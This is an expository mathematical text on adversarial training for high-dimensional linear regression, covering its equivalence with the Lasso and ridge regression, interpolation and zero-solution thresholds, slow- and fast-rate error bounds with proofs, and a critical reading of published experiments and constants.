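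Unlike a linear estimator, a nonlinear one can be badly wrong at isolated points that random inputs almost never hit, so its ordinary risk does not reflect these errors. An attacker can move inputs onto those points, even with a radius as small as exp(−n) if the points are dense enough. Peng and Yang avoid this problem by dividing the cube into cells and fitting one polynomial per cell, with a bandwidth at least of order δ. Their estimator attains the minimax rate, and a version that does not require knowledge of m or δ attains it up to a logarithmic factor. They leave open whether adversarial training is optimal in this setting.

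## Equivalence with known regularisers and the first error bound, 2023

In 2023, Ribeiro and colleagues studied plain adversarial training, which, unlike two-stage estimators, does not correct an ordinary estimate for a known attack. They worked out which familiar estimators it coincides with as δ grows. When p exceeds n, a small δ gives coefficients that fit the training data exactly, and a large δ gives the zero vector. In between, the solutions resemble those of the Lasso under ℓ∞-perturbation and those of ridge regression under ℓ2-perturbation. Ribeiro and colleagues also proved a bound on the prediction error of adversarial training.

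### The jump with a single observation

Take one observation with y = 1 and an input x of Euclidean length one, under ℓ2-perturbation. Any part of β perpendicular to x makes β longer without changing the prediction, so the best β has the form ax for some number a. The square root of the training criterion is then

|1 − a| + δ|a|.

Between a = 0 and a = 1 this is a straight line with slope δ − 1. If δ is below 1, the line falls and the minimum is at a = 1, an exact fit. If δ is above 1, the line rises and the minimum is at a = 0. At δ = 1 the line is flat, and every a from 0 to 1 is optimal. The estimate therefore jumps from an exact fit to zero as δ increases past 1.

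Ridge regression and the Lasso add a penalty to the squared residual instead of squaring the sum of the residual and the penalty, and their coefficient a shrinks gradually as λ increases. Ridge minimises (1 − a)² + λa², which gives a = 1/(1 + λ). The Lasso minimises (1 − a)² + λ|a|, which gives a = 1 − λ/2 until a reaches zero at λ = 2.

| δ or λ | Adversarial training | Lasso | Ridge |
|---|---|---|---|
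| 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| 1.1 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.48 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 |

With more observations, there is usually a range of δ between the exact fit and the zero vector.

### How long the exact fit lasts

When p exceeds n and the rows of X are linearly independent, many coefficient vectors fit the responses exactly. The training criterion equals δ²‖β‖∗² for each of them, so the best exact fit is the one with the smallest dual norm, called the minimum-norm interpolator β̄. Adversarial training returns β̄ for every δ up to a positive threshold, whereas lasso and ridge solutions approach such interpolators only as λ goes to zero.

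The threshold comes from the dual of the first optimisation problem. The norm of β̄ equals the largest value of α'y over all vectors α with n entries and ‖X'α‖ ≤ 1, where ‖·‖ is the norm that limits the attack. If the fit may miss yᵢ by a small amount h, the norm of the coefficients can fall by about |α̂ᵢ|h, where α̂ is the α that attains the maximum.

Missing yᵢ by h raises the training criterion by about 2δ‖β̄‖∗h/n. The shorter coefficient vector lowers it by about 2δ²‖β̄‖∗|α̂ᵢ|h. The miss pays off only if δ|α̂ᵢ| > 1/n, so the exact fit is optimal up to

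δ̄ = 1/(n‖α̂‖∞).

The proof by Ribeiro and colleagues uses subgradients, which extend the gradient to functions with kinks. At a kink, a convex function has many subgradients, one for each plane that touches its graph there from below. A point minimises the function exactly when zero is a subgradient at that point.

1. At β̄ all residuals are zero, so |yᵢ − xᵢ'β| has a kink there. Its subgradients are ρᵢxᵢ, where ρᵢ can be any number from −1 to 1.
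2. The subgradients of the whole criterion are therefore 2δ‖β̄‖∗(X'ρ/n + δg), where g is a subgradient of the dual norm at β̄.
3. The vector X'α̂ is a valid choice of g, because its norm is at most one and its inner product with β̄ is α̂'Xβ̄ = α̂'y = ‖β̄‖∗.
4. Setting ρ = −nδα̂ makes the expression zero. This choice is allowed if no entry of ρ exceeds one in absolute value, which means δ ≤ δ̄.

If the dual problem has only one solution α̂, no other ρ works, because the rows of X are linearly independent. Under ℓ∞-perturbation the dual problem can have several solutions, for instance when β̄ has fewer than n nonzero coefficients, so Stefansson and colleagues define the threshold using the solution whose largest entry is smallest.

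The jump had already appeared in *Surprises in adversarially-trained linear regression* (Ribeiro, Zachariah and Schön, 2022), which stated that training interpolates whenever δ is below the smallest nonzero entry of X in absolute value. This is false for the inputs (1, 1.01) and (1.01, 1) with responses 1 and −1. The only exact fit is (−100, 100), whose coefficients are large because nearly identical inputs have opposite responses. Under ℓ∞-perturbation with δ = 0.5, this fit has a training criterion of (0.5 × 200)² = 10,000, while the zero vector has a criterion of 1, so training does not interpolate. Here α̂ = (100, −100), so the exact threshold is 0.005, far below the smallest entry of X, which is 1.

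Ribeiro and colleagues also bound δ̄ without solving the dual problem. Under ℓ∞-perturbation, nδ̄ lies between σₙ/√p and √p·σ₁, where σ₁ and σₙ are the largest and smallest singular values of X. For standard normal inputs with n = 60 and p = 200, the resulting bounds on δ̄ are far apart, at about 0.0075 and 5.2.

### When the solution is zero

The zero vector minimises the training criterion exactly when

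δ ≥ ‖X'y‖/‖y‖₁,

with the attack norm in the numerator, so ‖X'y‖∞ under ℓ∞-perturbation. The argument again looks for a zero subgradient. At β = 0 the residuals are the responses themselves, and the subgradients of the criterion are (2/n)(−X'y + δ‖y‖₁z), where z can be any vector with ‖z‖ ≤ 1. Some z makes this zero if and only if ‖X'y‖ ≤ δ‖y‖₁.

If the inputs have mean zero and variance one and the responses are normal with mean zero, the threshold under ℓ∞-perturbation is about 1.25 times the largest absolute correlation between an input and the response. The threshold therefore never exceeds about 1.25, however strong the signal.

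The threshold depends on how the user centres the data. If the inputs have mean zero, adding a constant to positive responses leaves X'y unchanged and increases ‖y‖₁, so the coefficients reach zero at a smaller δ. Because the model has no intercept, the large average response acts like extra noise. Centring the responses first avoids this.

### Where the solution coincides with the Lasso

Between the two thresholds, the product of ‖β‖₁ and the average absolute residual is the only term of the expanded criterion that differs in kind from a Lasso penalty. This term prevents an exact equivalence in general, because the average absolute residual changes with β.

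The equivalence is exact if that average stays constant near the solution. Write sᵢ for the sign of the ith residual at β̂, and suppose that no residual is zero. Near β̂ the sum of absolute residuals is s'(y − Xβ) = s'y − (X's)'β. If X's = 0, this is just s'y, and β̂ also minimises

(1/n) Σ (yᵢ − xᵢ'β)² + (δ‖β‖₁ + s'y/n)².

The second term increases with ‖β‖₁, so β̂ is a Lasso solution for some λ. Differentiating with respect to ‖β‖₁ gives λ = 2δ(s'y/n + δ‖β̂‖₁). Because λ depends on β̂, it can't be computed from δ before fitting the model.

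Ribeiro and colleagues show that X's = 0 when every column of X has mean zero, all responses are positive, and ‖β̂‖₁ is at most the smallest ratio yᵢ/‖xᵢ‖∞. By Hölder's inequality, no prediction then exceeds its response, so all residuals are positive and s is a vector of ones. X's is therefore the vector of column sums, which is zero. The same argument connects ℓ2-perturbation with ridge regression.

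These conditions are unusual for a regression. With centred inputs and no intercept, the predictions scatter around zero, so all residuals are positive only if the responses lie well above zero. Centring the responses therefore breaks the exact equivalence.

Ribeiro and colleagues argue that X's/n is close to zero in large samples when the inputs are distributed symmetrically around zero, because flipping the sign of a symmetric input does not change its distribution. The argument holds if the residual signs s are independent of the inputs, but a penalised fit leaves part of the signal in the residuals, so their signs are correlated with the inputs.

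For Gaussian data, the similarity has a better explanation that needs no assumption about the signs. With unlimited data, the training criterion equals the adversarial risk R(β), which by the earlier formula increases with both the ordinary risk E(β) and the norm ‖β‖₁. Its minimiser therefore has the lowest ordinary risk among vectors whose ℓ1 norm is no larger than its own, and the vectors with this property are exactly the Lasso solutions.

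### Changing rows and changing columns

The worst-case problem of Xu and colleagues limits the change to each column of X and leads to the square-root Lasso. Ribeiro and colleagues show that it leads to adversarial training if each row of the change Δ has norm at most δ instead. Each row affects only its own residual, so the attacker can maximise the squared residuals separately, and taking the square root of their sum does not change the minimiser.

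If no entry of Δ exceeds δ in absolute value, no column is longer than √n·δ. An adversary with column budgets of √n·δ can therefore make any change allowed under ℓ∞-perturbation, and can also concentrate the changes on a few observations. Suppose there are two observations with residuals 3 and 1, ‖β‖₁ = 1 and δ = 0.1. The ℓ∞ attack increases both residuals by 0.1, to 3.1 and 1.1, for a mean square of 5.41. The column attack increases them in the ratio 3 to 1, to about 3.13 and 1.04, for a mean square of 5.46. The two attacks raise the mean square equally only when all residuals have the same absolute value.

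### The slow-rate theorem

For a fixed X, Ribeiro and colleagues prove that if

δ > 3‖X'ε‖∞/‖ε‖₁,

then adversarial training under ℓ∞-perturbation satisfies

‖X(β̂ − β*)‖²/n ≤ 8δ‖β*‖₁ (‖ε‖₁/n + 10δ‖β*‖₁).

The theorem requires neither sparsity nor a restricted eigenvalue condition. Under Gaussian noise, setting δ to a suitable constant times √(log p / n) meets the theorem's condition on δ with high probability. If ‖β*‖₁ stays bounded, the prediction error is then of order √(log p / n), the slow rate.

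Let v = β̂ − β*, and let T be the sum of absolute residuals at β̂. This proof starts from the optimality condition, whereas the Lasso proof compares the criterion at β̂ and β*.

1. Zero is a subgradient of the criterion at β̂. Taking the inner product of that subgradient with v, and using the convexity of the ℓ1 norm, gives

   ‖Xv‖²/n ≤ ε'Xv/n + (δ/n)(‖ε‖₁ − 2T)‖β̂‖₁ + (δ/n)T‖β*‖₁ + δ²‖β̂‖₁(‖β*‖₁ − ‖β̂‖₁).

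2. As in the Lasso proof, ε'Xv is at most ‖X'ε‖∞‖v‖₁. The condition on δ makes this smaller than δ‖ε‖₁‖v‖₁/3.
3. T depends on the unknown fit. But the residual vector is ε − Xv, so T differs from ‖ε‖₁ by at most ‖Xv‖₁, which is at most √n‖Xv‖. Substituting these limits leaves a quadratic inequality u² ≤ bu + c, where u = ‖Xv‖/√n is the square root of the prediction error and b = δ(‖β*‖₁ + 1.5‖β̂‖₁).
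4. A real number u can satisfy the inequality only if b² + 4c ≥ 0. If ‖β̂‖₁ were larger than 8‖β*‖₁, c would be too negative for this, so ‖β̂‖₁ ≤ 8‖β*‖₁.
5. The quadratic inequality also implies u² ≤ b² + 2c. Inserting the limit on ‖β̂‖₁ gives the theorem.

The fourth step has no counterpart in the Lasso's slow-rate proof. In adversarial training, the weight on the norm depends on the residuals of the fit, so the proof must first rule out a very large β̂.

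An exact fit cannot achieve the slow rate. If Xβ̂ = y, then X(β̂ − β*) = ε, so the prediction error is about σ² however large n is. For large n, the radius in the theorem must therefore exceed the interpolation threshold δ̄.

### Why the noise level cancels

If the noise doubles, ‖X'ε‖∞ and ‖ε‖₁ both double, so the condition on δ stays the same. The user can choose δ without knowing the noise level σ, which makes adversarial training pivotal, like the square-root Lasso. Ribeiro and colleagues also give a theorem of the same form for the Lasso, which bounds its prediction error by 8λ‖β*‖₁ if λ > 3‖X'ε‖∞/n.

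At the smallest allowed penalties, the Lasso bound equals the first term of the adversarial training bound, because δ‖ε‖₁/n corresponds to λ. The adversarial training bound also has the term 80δ²‖β*‖₁², which falls like 1/n and eventually becomes negligible, though with these constants that takes a very large sample. Stefansson and colleagues later gave a shorter proof that reduces the 3 in the condition to 2 and the constants 8 and 80 to 6 and 2.

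The table shows the bounds at the smallest allowed penalties for p = 10,000, ten coefficients equal to one and σ = 1. The values are based on the approximations ‖X'ε‖∞ ≈ σ√(2n log p) and ‖ε‖₁/n ≈ 0.80σ, where the columns of X have root-mean-square value one.

| n | δ in the 2023 theorem | Lasso bound | Adversarial training, 2023 | Adversarial training, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.51 | 33 | 2,100 | 39 |
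| 10,000 | 0.16 | 10 | 219 | 7.5 |
| 100,000 | 0.051 | 3.3 | 24 | 1.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.016 | 1.0 | 3.1 | 0.54 |

When inputs are uncorrelated, always predicting zero gives an error of roughly 10. The 2023 bound drops below that value only somewhere between 100,000 and a million observations. The 2026 column is below the Lasso column for large n only because the Lasso theorem in this comparison also has a loose constant.

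The radius in the theorem is also too large for practical use. In a regression with n = 252 and p = 16,000, it is roughly 1.04, and at that radius the zero vector is optimal unless some input's correlation with the response is above about 0.83.

### Experiments on solution paths

The first dataset has n = 442 diabetes patients and p = 10 inputs: age, sex, body mass index, blood pressure and six blood measurements. The response measures how far the disease had progressed a year later. Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) computed solutions for 200 values of δ, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, and plotted the coefficients against ‖β̂‖₁. The curves for the Lasso and for ℓ∞-perturbation are almost indistinguishable, even on the part of the path where the condition for exact equivalence does not hold.

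Ridge regression and ℓ2-perturbation also give similar coefficient paths, except when the penalty is strong. Ridge coefficients shrink slowly and never all reach zero, while the adversarially trained ones drop to zero together at δ ≈ 0.3.

The second experiment tests the interpolation threshold on synthetic data with n = 60, p = 200, and standard normal inputs and noise. Over five repetitions, the training error of ridge regression and the Lasso falls gradually as the penalty weakens, while that of adversarial training drops abruptly to the level of rounding error at the calculated δ̄. The same happened in the other settings Ribeiro and colleagues tried, including random nonlinear features of the diabetes data. In the 2022 experiments, adding features while keeping δ fixed also produced an abrupt switch to an exact fit.

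### Predicting wheat traits

Ribeiro and colleagues trained on half of the 504 wheat lines and tested on the other half. Each input records whether the genome differs from a reference at one position. They drew random subsets of 1,000 to 16,000 positions, repeated each draw five times and chose every penalty by grid search.

With 1,000 positions, the Lasso and adversarial training with ℓ∞ perturbations predict much better than the minimum ℓ1-norm interpolator, which is the exact fit with the smallest ℓ1 norm. As the number of positions grows, the three methods perform similarly, so careful tuning gains little over an exact fit. The minimum ℓ2-norm interpolator predicts better than the ℓ1 version at 1,000 positions but worse when there are many.

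Ribeiro and colleagues ran a separate experiment to test the pivotal property, which is that δ can be set without knowing the noise level σ. Grid search could not test this because it tunes δ to the data. They replaced the unknown noise with a random normal vector ξ and set δ = 0.5‖X'ξ‖∞/‖ξ‖₁. Adversarial training then did about as well as a Lasso tuned by five-fold cross-validation. But they chose the factor 0.5 by trial, after the theorem's factor of 3 proved too conservative. The result therefore supports the pivotal property, but not the claim that the theorem gives a usable radius.

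In their 2024 work on solvers, Ribeiro and colleagues use a factor of 1, setting the default radius to the 95th percentile of ‖X'ξ‖∞/‖ξ‖₁ over many simulated vectors ξ. By the formula for the zero solution, responses that are pure Gaussian noise then give all-zero coefficients 95% of the time. This radius is still too small for the conditions of the slow-rate theorems. On the wheat data, adversarial training with the default radius explains 35% of the variance in the test responses, compared with 38% for the cross-validated Lasso. The interquartile ranges, 27–46% and 27–41%, overlap almost entirely.

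When an attacker moves the test inputs by up to 0.2 in each coordinate, adversarial training with the default setting has a higher R² than the Lasso on all seven regression datasets. It scores 0.20 against the Lasso's 0.04 on the diabetes data, and 0.18 against −0.37 on data about abalone shells, where a negative value means worse than predicting the mean. The gap is much smaller for diamond prices, at 0.64 against 0.61. However, cross-validation tunes the Lasso for clean inputs, so the comparison does not show whether a Lasso with a larger λ would have been equally robust.

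The best training radius δ sometimes differed from the attack radius at test time. In the wheat results, this happened even without an attack, when the test radius is zero. Training with a vanishing δ returns the interpolator, which at 1,000 positions predicts worse than a fit with a larger δ. The training radius also has to shrink the fit enough to control the noise in a limited sample, and the amount of shrinkage needed for this does not depend on the attack.

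### Interpolators under attack, and the factor √p

The estimator β̄ solves adversarial training at radius δ̄. By the earlier bounds on adversarial risk, an attack of radius δ_test on a new observation increases the root-mean-square error of β̄ by at most δ_test‖β̄‖∗. Ribeiro and colleagues rewrite this bound as δ_test/δ̄ times the square root of the training criterion at δ̄. That square root equals δ̄‖β̄‖∗, so δ̄ cancels, and the formula alone does not show that a larger δ̄ makes β̄ more robust on new data.

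The dual problem supplies the missing step. Since ‖β̄‖∗ = α̂'y ≤ ‖α̂‖∞‖y‖₁, the increase is at most

(δ_test/δ̄) · ‖y‖₁/n.

Adding features does not change the average absolute response ‖y‖₁/n, so the limit falls as δ̄ rises. In the experiments, δ̄ grew relative to the typical norm of an input as the number of features p increased. When the attack was 1% of that norm, the interpolators' error under attack fell as p increased.

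This holds only if the attack uses the same norm as the training. Suppose β̄ has the smallest ℓ2 norm among exact fits, but the attacker may move every coordinate by up to δ_test. The damage then depends on ‖β̄‖₁, which can be as large as √p‖β̄‖₂, so the guarantee weakens by a factor of √p. An ℓ∞ attack can be longer than an ℓ2 attack of the same radius by the same factor.

The full factor of √p applies when all coefficients have the same absolute value. If the coefficients look like draws from a normal distribution, the factor is about 0.8√p, or about 100 for p = 16,000. If only k coefficients are nonzero, it is at most √k, but minimum-ℓ2 interpolators are rarely sparse, so the factor usually grows with p. This growth explains why adding features made such interpolators more vulnerable to ℓ∞ attacks in the experiments of Ribeiro and Schön. Training against ℓ∞ attacks carries no such penalty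 under an ℓ2 attack of the same radius, because ‖β‖₂ never exceeds ‖β‖₁.

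## The fast rate under a restricted eigenvalue condition, 2024

The slow-rate theorem does not use sparsity, and its bound on the prediction error falls only as 1/√n. At NeurIPS 2024, Xie and Huo added the two assumptions behind the Lasso's fast rate: a sparse β* and a restricted eigenvalue condition on X. Under these assumptions, they proved that adversarial training with ℓ∞-perturbation has a prediction error of order s log p / n, and they concluded that this rate is minimax optimal up to a logarithmic factor. The proof is sound, but the bound also depends on the length of β*, which narrows the sense in which the method is optimal, and its constants are so large that the bound is useful only for enormous samples.

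### The theorem

The theorem needs five assumptions:

- The responses are y = Xβ* + ε, with a fixed X and independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ.
- Every column of X has a root-mean-square value of at most one.
- β* is zero outside a set S of at most s coordinates.
- X satisfies the restricted eigenvalue condition with a constant γ > 0 on the same cone as for the Lasso, ‖v_Sᶜ‖₁ ≤ 3‖v_S‖₁.
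- The perturbation radius satisfies δ ≥ 2‖X'ε‖∞/‖ε‖₁.

The conclusion is

‖X(β̂ − β*)‖²/n ≤ 6δ²s · max{ 9(‖ε‖₁/n)²/γ², 164‖β*‖₂² }.

When δ is of order √(log p / n), δ²s is of order s log p / n. The first entry in the maximum is about 5.7σ²/γ², because the average absolute value of Gaussian noise is close to 0.80σ. The second entry has no counterpart in the Lasso's bound.

Xie and Huo also assume p > n, but their proof never uses it. The Gaussian assumption matters only later, for choosing δ. Once the last condition on δ holds, the inequality is true for any noise vector.

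### The proof

Let v = β̂ − β* be the error, u = ‖Xv‖/√n the square root of the prediction error, and m = ‖ε‖₁/n the average absolute noise. Also let b̂ = ‖β̂‖₁ and b = ‖β*‖₁.

**A limit on the size of the estimate.** As in the slow-rate theorem, the proof must first rule out a very large β̂. Xie and Huo take the inner product of the optimality condition with v and arrive at a quadratic inequality in u:

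u² ≤ δ(5b̂/3 + b)u + δm(3b/2 − b̂/6) + δ²b̂(b − b̂).

A real u can satisfy this only if the discriminant is not negative, which means

(δ²/9)(9b² + 66b·b̂ − 11b̂²) + (2δm/3)(9b − b̂) ≥ 0.

If b̂ were larger than 9b, both terms would be negative. Hence ‖β̂‖₁ ≤ 9‖β*‖₁.

The fraction 5/3 appears because Xie and Huo deliberately weaken the coefficient on the sum of absolute residuals in the inequality from −2 to −5/3. With the full coefficient, the terms in b̂² would cancel in the discriminant, and b̂ could be large when δb is large compared with m.

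**The basic inequality.** The training criterion is no larger at β̂ than at β*. The proof bounds the noise term ε'Xv/n by Hölder's inequality and the condition on δ, exactly as for the Lasso. It also needs a lower limit on the sum of absolute residuals at β̂, and uses the triangle inequality: this sum is at least ‖ε‖₁ − ‖Xv‖₁, and ‖Xv‖₁/n is at most u. The result is

u² ≤ δmG + 2δb̂u + δ²(b² − b̂²), with G = ‖v‖₁ + 2b − 2b̂.

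The rest depends on the sign of G.

**Outside the cone.** Suppose G ≤ 0. Then b̂ ≥ b, so the first and third terms on the right are at most zero, and u ≤ 2δb̂ ≤ 18δb. Since β* has at most s nonzero entries, b² ≤ s‖β*‖₂², and therefore

u² ≤ 324δ²s‖β*‖₂².

No condition on X is needed here, because the estimate has a larger ℓ1 norm than β* and the penalty on that excess outweighs the noise.

**Inside the cone.** Suppose G ≥ 0. Splitting the ℓ1 norms into their parts on and off S gives G ≤ 3‖v_S‖₁ − ‖v_Sᶜ‖₁, so v lies in the cone and the restricted eigenvalue condition applies. The middle term 2δb̂u is at most u²/2 + 2δ²b̂². Moving u²/2 to the left and using b̂ ≤ 9b leaves

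u²/2 ≤ 3δm‖v_S‖₁ + 82δ²b² ≤ 3δm√s·u/γ + 82δ²s‖β*‖₂².

Solving this quadratic for u gives the theorem, with (1 + √2)² ≈ 5.83 rounded up to 6.

### Setting the radius

The condition on δ involves the unknown noise, so a user needs a value that meets it with high probability. Two bounds provide one.

1. The largest entry of X'ε/n is at most 2σ√(log p / n) in absolute value, with probability at least 1 − 2/p.
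2. The average absolute noise is at least σ(√(2/π) − 1/10) ≈ 0.70σ, except with a probability that shrinks exponentially in n.

Dividing one by the other, σ cancels, and

δ = 4/(√(2/π) − 1/10) · √(log p / n) ≈ 5.73√(log p / n)

is large enough. The square root in the denominator has to cover only 2/π for the constant to follow from these two bounds. If it covered the whole difference 2/π − 1/10, the constant would be 5.46. That also works in large samples, because ‖ε‖₁/n settles near 0.80σ and the smaller constant needs only 0.73σ, but the exponential probability then has a different rate.

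With this δ, Xie and Huo replace 6δ²s in the bound with 384 s log p / n. Their formula for δ gives a constant of about 197, but 384 is still correct because it holds for any δ up to 8√(log p / n).

Their last corollary takes a number R that is at least 2√41‖β*‖₂ and larger than 6σ/γ, and shows that the prediction error is at most 384R² s log p / n with high probability. They use this bound to compare the method with the minimax rate.

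### In what sense the rate is optimal

For well-behaved designs, Raskutti and colleagues' minimax benchmark for prediction error is of order σ² s log(p/s) / n. Xie and Huo's rate has log p instead of log(p/s). They include the qualification "up to a logarithmic factor" in their abstract but omit it from their conference slides, where they write that the rate "matches minimax lower bound".

The logarithm is the smaller issue. With p = 500 and s = 8, log p is 6.2 and log(p/s) is 4.1. ℓ1 methods can avoid this gap. In *Slope meets Lasso*, Bellec, Lecué and Tsybakov (2016) showed that a Lasso with a slightly smaller penalty attains the rate σ² s log(2ep/s) / n, where e is Euler's number. That penalty depends on s, but they also give a data-driven version for when s is unknown. A smaller δ might close the gap for adversarial training too, but Xie and Huo's proof does not cover that case.

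The term in ‖β*‖₂² is more serious because the minimax error is proportional to σ², whereas R² is at least 164‖β*‖₂² however small the noise is. Reducing σ from 1 to 0.01 lowers the minimax error by a factor of 10,000, but the bound for adversarial training eventually stops decreasing as σ falls. The class of all s-sparse vectors includes vectors with arbitrarily large norm, so the theorem gives no finite guarantee over the whole class.

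The theorem proves optimality up to the logarithmic factor over a smaller class, the s-sparse vectors whose length is at most a fixed multiple of σ. This restriction bounds the signal-to-noise ratio. The lower bound still applies to this class in large samples because the vectors in its proof have squared length of order σ² s log(p/s) / n, which shrinks as n grows. The result also requires γ to stay bounded away from zero, as the Lasso's rate does.

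Stefansson and colleagues later proved a fast rate for a wider family of estimators. Their bound still contains ‖β*‖₁ and has s² where Xie and Huo's has s.

### Where the extra term comes from

The term in β* enters through the triangle inequality in the proof's second step. That inequality allows for a fit that reduces the average absolute residual by as much as ‖Xv‖₁/n. A reduction that large would require Xv to have the same sign as the noise in every observation, which is very unlikely with a sparse β* and many observations.

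A small change to the argument takes advantage of this. Let g be the vector of signs of the noise. Since the absolute value is convex, |εᵢ − t| ≥ |εᵢ| − gᵢt for every t, so the fit can reduce the sum of absolute residuals by at most g'Xv. Hölder's inequality bounds this by ‖X'g‖∞‖v‖₁. If δ is also at least 4‖X'g‖∞/n, the basic inequality becomes

u² ≤ δmG + δ²b̂‖v‖₁/2 + δ²(b² − b̂²).

When b̂ ≥ b, the last two terms add up to at most δ²b̂G/2. When b̂ < b, they add up to at most δ²bG. Either way the right side is a positive multiple of G, so G cannot be negative, and the case outside the cone disappears. Moreover, G ≥ 0 implies 2b̂ − 2b ≤ ‖v‖₁ ≤ b̂ + b, hence b̂ ≤ 3b. The separate limit on the size of the estimate is no longer necessary. Applying the restricted eigenvalue condition to G ≤ 3‖v_S‖₁ gives

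‖X(β̂ − β*)‖²/n ≤ (9δ²s/γ²) · (‖ε‖₁/n + 1.5δ‖β*‖₁)².

The choice δ = 8√(log p / n) satisfies the extra condition with probability at least 1 − 2/p, by Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds sums of independent bounded variables. The true coefficients now appear multiplied by δ, so for fixed β* and σ their contribution vanishes faster than s log p / n. The rate is σ² s log p / n as long as ‖β*‖₁ is at most of order σ√(n / log p), which grows with n.

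The next table compares the bounds for p = 10,000, ten coefficients equal to one, σ = γ = 1 and δ = 8√(log p / n). The slow-rate column uses the constants from 2026.

| n | Slow-rate bound | Fast-rate bound, Xie and Huo | Fast-rate bound, modified proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 155 | 58,000 | 8,000 |
| 10,000 | 23 | 5,800 | 105 |
| 100,000 | 4.9 | 580 | 2.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.3 | 58 | 0.07 |

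The published fast-rate bound falls below the slow-rate bound only at about 2.5 billion observations. With the modified proof, it does so before 100,000 observations. The zero vector's error is again about 10 for uncorrelated inputs.

Even the remaining term may be an artefact. For Gaussian inputs and unlimited data, the training criterion equals the adversarial risk R(β), whose minimiser is a Lasso solution. If the inputs are also uncorrelated with variance one, the ordinary risk is E = σ² + ‖β − β*‖₂². Comparing how R responds to small changes in E and in ‖β‖₁ then gives the Lasso penalty, with c ≈ 0.80 as before:

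λ = 2δ√E · (c + a)/(1 + ca), where a = δ‖β‖₁/√E.

The fraction is c when a is zero and rises towards 1/c ≈ 1.25 as a grows. However large β* is, the penalty therefore stays between 1.6 and 2.5 times δ√E. A Lasso with this penalty moves each of the s nonzero coefficients by at most λ/2, so the clean error ‖β̂ − β*‖₂² is at most sδ²E/c². Substituting the formula for E and solving gives

‖β̂ − β*‖₂² ≤ σ²δ²s/(c² − δ²s) for δ < c/√s.

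The length of β* has dropped out altogether, and without noise the error is zero.

This is exact for unlimited data, but its extension to finite samples is only heuristic. When β* is very large, the product of ‖β‖₁ and the average absolute residual dominates the criterion, and adversarial training behaves like ℓ1-penalised least absolute deviations, which uses the average absolute residual instead of the average squared residual. With Gaussian noise, that method has a variance π/2 ≈ 1.57 times that of least squares. A first-order expansion therefore suggests that a large β* increases the error by a constant factor but does not change the rate, if δ²s is small. No published proof establishes this for adversarial training.

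### The simulated rate and the theorem's radius

Xie and Huo tested the rate on synthetic data with p = 500 and σ = 0.1. Eight coefficients were nonzero: 0.1, 0.15, 0.2, 0.25, 0.9, 0.95, 1 and 1.05. They increased n from 50 to 400, drew five samples at each size and plotted the logarithm of the prediction error against the logarithm of n. The slope was close to −1, as the theorem predicts. A second model, with p = 600 and n up to 550, gave the same slope.

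However, they set δ = 1/√n instead of the theorem's radius. This has the same dependence on n but drops the constant 5.73 and the factor √(log p). At n = 400, δ is 0.05, while the theorem's formula gives 0.71.

The formula's radius, δ = 0.71, would have been too large for a useful fit. The paper does not state how the inputs were generated, but if they were uncorrelated with variance one, the zero vector would be the solution at any radius at or above ‖X'y‖∞/‖y‖₁, which is about 0.66, give or take a few hundredths for sampling variation. Training at δ = 0.71 would therefore usually return all-zero coefficients, with a prediction error of ‖β*‖₂² ≈ 3.95. The theorem still holds in this case because its bound is about 15,900, some 4,000 times this error.

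For uncorrelated inputs, the bound is 984δ²s times the zero vector's error whenever the term in β* is the larger one. The bound improves on predicting zero only if n exceeds about 32,000 s log p, which is 1.6 million observations when s = 8 and p = 500. If p > n, as the paper assumes, the minimum for s = 8 rises to almost four million.

The theorem does not apply at the radius they used, 0.05. Its condition, δ ≥ 2‖X'ε‖∞/‖ε‖₁, requires a radius of roughly 0.4 at n = 400, eight times as large. The simulation is therefore good evidence that the error of adversarial training can fall like 1/n when n is below p, but it does not test the theorem. It also holds p and s fixed within each model, so it cannot distinguish s log p / n from another rate with the same dependence on n. The later simulation by Stefansson and colleagues also found a slope of −1, but with only ten coefficients, where ordinary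 least squares has an error of order 1/n too.

The penalty shrinks the estimated coefficients. At n = 400, the eight averages in the first model are 0.06, 0.13, 0.17, 0.23, 0.86, 0.91, 0.96 and 1.02, each 0.02 to 0.04 below the true value. The large coefficients shrink by about as much as the small ones, which is typical of an ℓ1 penalty. With uncorrelated inputs of variance one, these shortfalls alone would produce a prediction error of about 0.009. The plotted errors at n = 400 are several times smaller, so the inputs probably had a variance well below one. That would make the theorem's radius even less suitable, because smaller inputs lower the radius at which the solution becomes zero.

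### Whether the rate-optimal radius protects against attacks

The theorem's radius shrinks as n grows, so adversarial training at that radius guards against smaller perturbations in larger samples. For p = 10,000, the radius is 0.55 at n = 1,000, 0.17 at n = 10,000 and 0.055 at n = 100,000.

The bound on the clean error above implies that training at radius δ on unlimited data raises that error by at most about δ²s/c² times the noise variance, as long as δ is well below c/√s. The theorem's radius is below c/√s only if n exceeds about 52 s log p. In smaller samples, the radius that guarantees the rate may be large enough to remove much of the signal.

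In larger samples the cost in accuracy is small, but so is the protection. Suppose the attacker's radius is a fixed δ_test. The square root of the adversarial risk is the root-mean-square value of |y − x'β| + δ_test‖β‖₁, so by the triangle inequality

|√R(β̂) − √R(β*)| ≤ ‖β̂ − β*‖_Σ + δ_test‖β̂ − β*‖₁,

where R is the adversarial risk at radius δ_test. If both errors on the right go to zero, the adversarial risk of the estimate approaches that of β*. (The fast-rate theorem bounds only the in-sample prediction error, so convergence in the ℓ1 norm needs a separate proof.) The inequality applies equally to the Lasso. Any two estimators that are consistent in this sense end up with the same robustness, whether or not their training involved an attack.

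In the earlier example with 25 coefficients equal to one and an attack radius of 0.3, this limit is bad. The table uses σ = 1, p = 10,000 and uncorrelated Gaussian inputs, sets the training radius by Xie and Huo's formula, and ignores sampling error. The attacker knows y.

| n | Training radius | Clean error | Adversarial risk at radius 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 0.32 | 25 | 26 |
| 10,000 | 0.17 | 3.8 | 42 |
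| 100,000 | 0.055 | 0.09 | 63 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.017 | 0.006 | 67 |
| Limit | 0 | 0 | 69 |

At n = 3,000, training returns the zero vector, which is the best defence against this attack. As the sample grows, the estimate recovers β* and the predictor becomes more accurate, but its adversarial risk rises by a factor of more than 2.5.

This conflict need not arise under weaker attacks. If the attacker does not know y and δ_test is below c/√s (0.16 in this example), β* is the most robust linear predictor. An estimator that converges to β* then approaches the lowest possible adversarial risk, and a training radius that shrinks to zero is the right choice.

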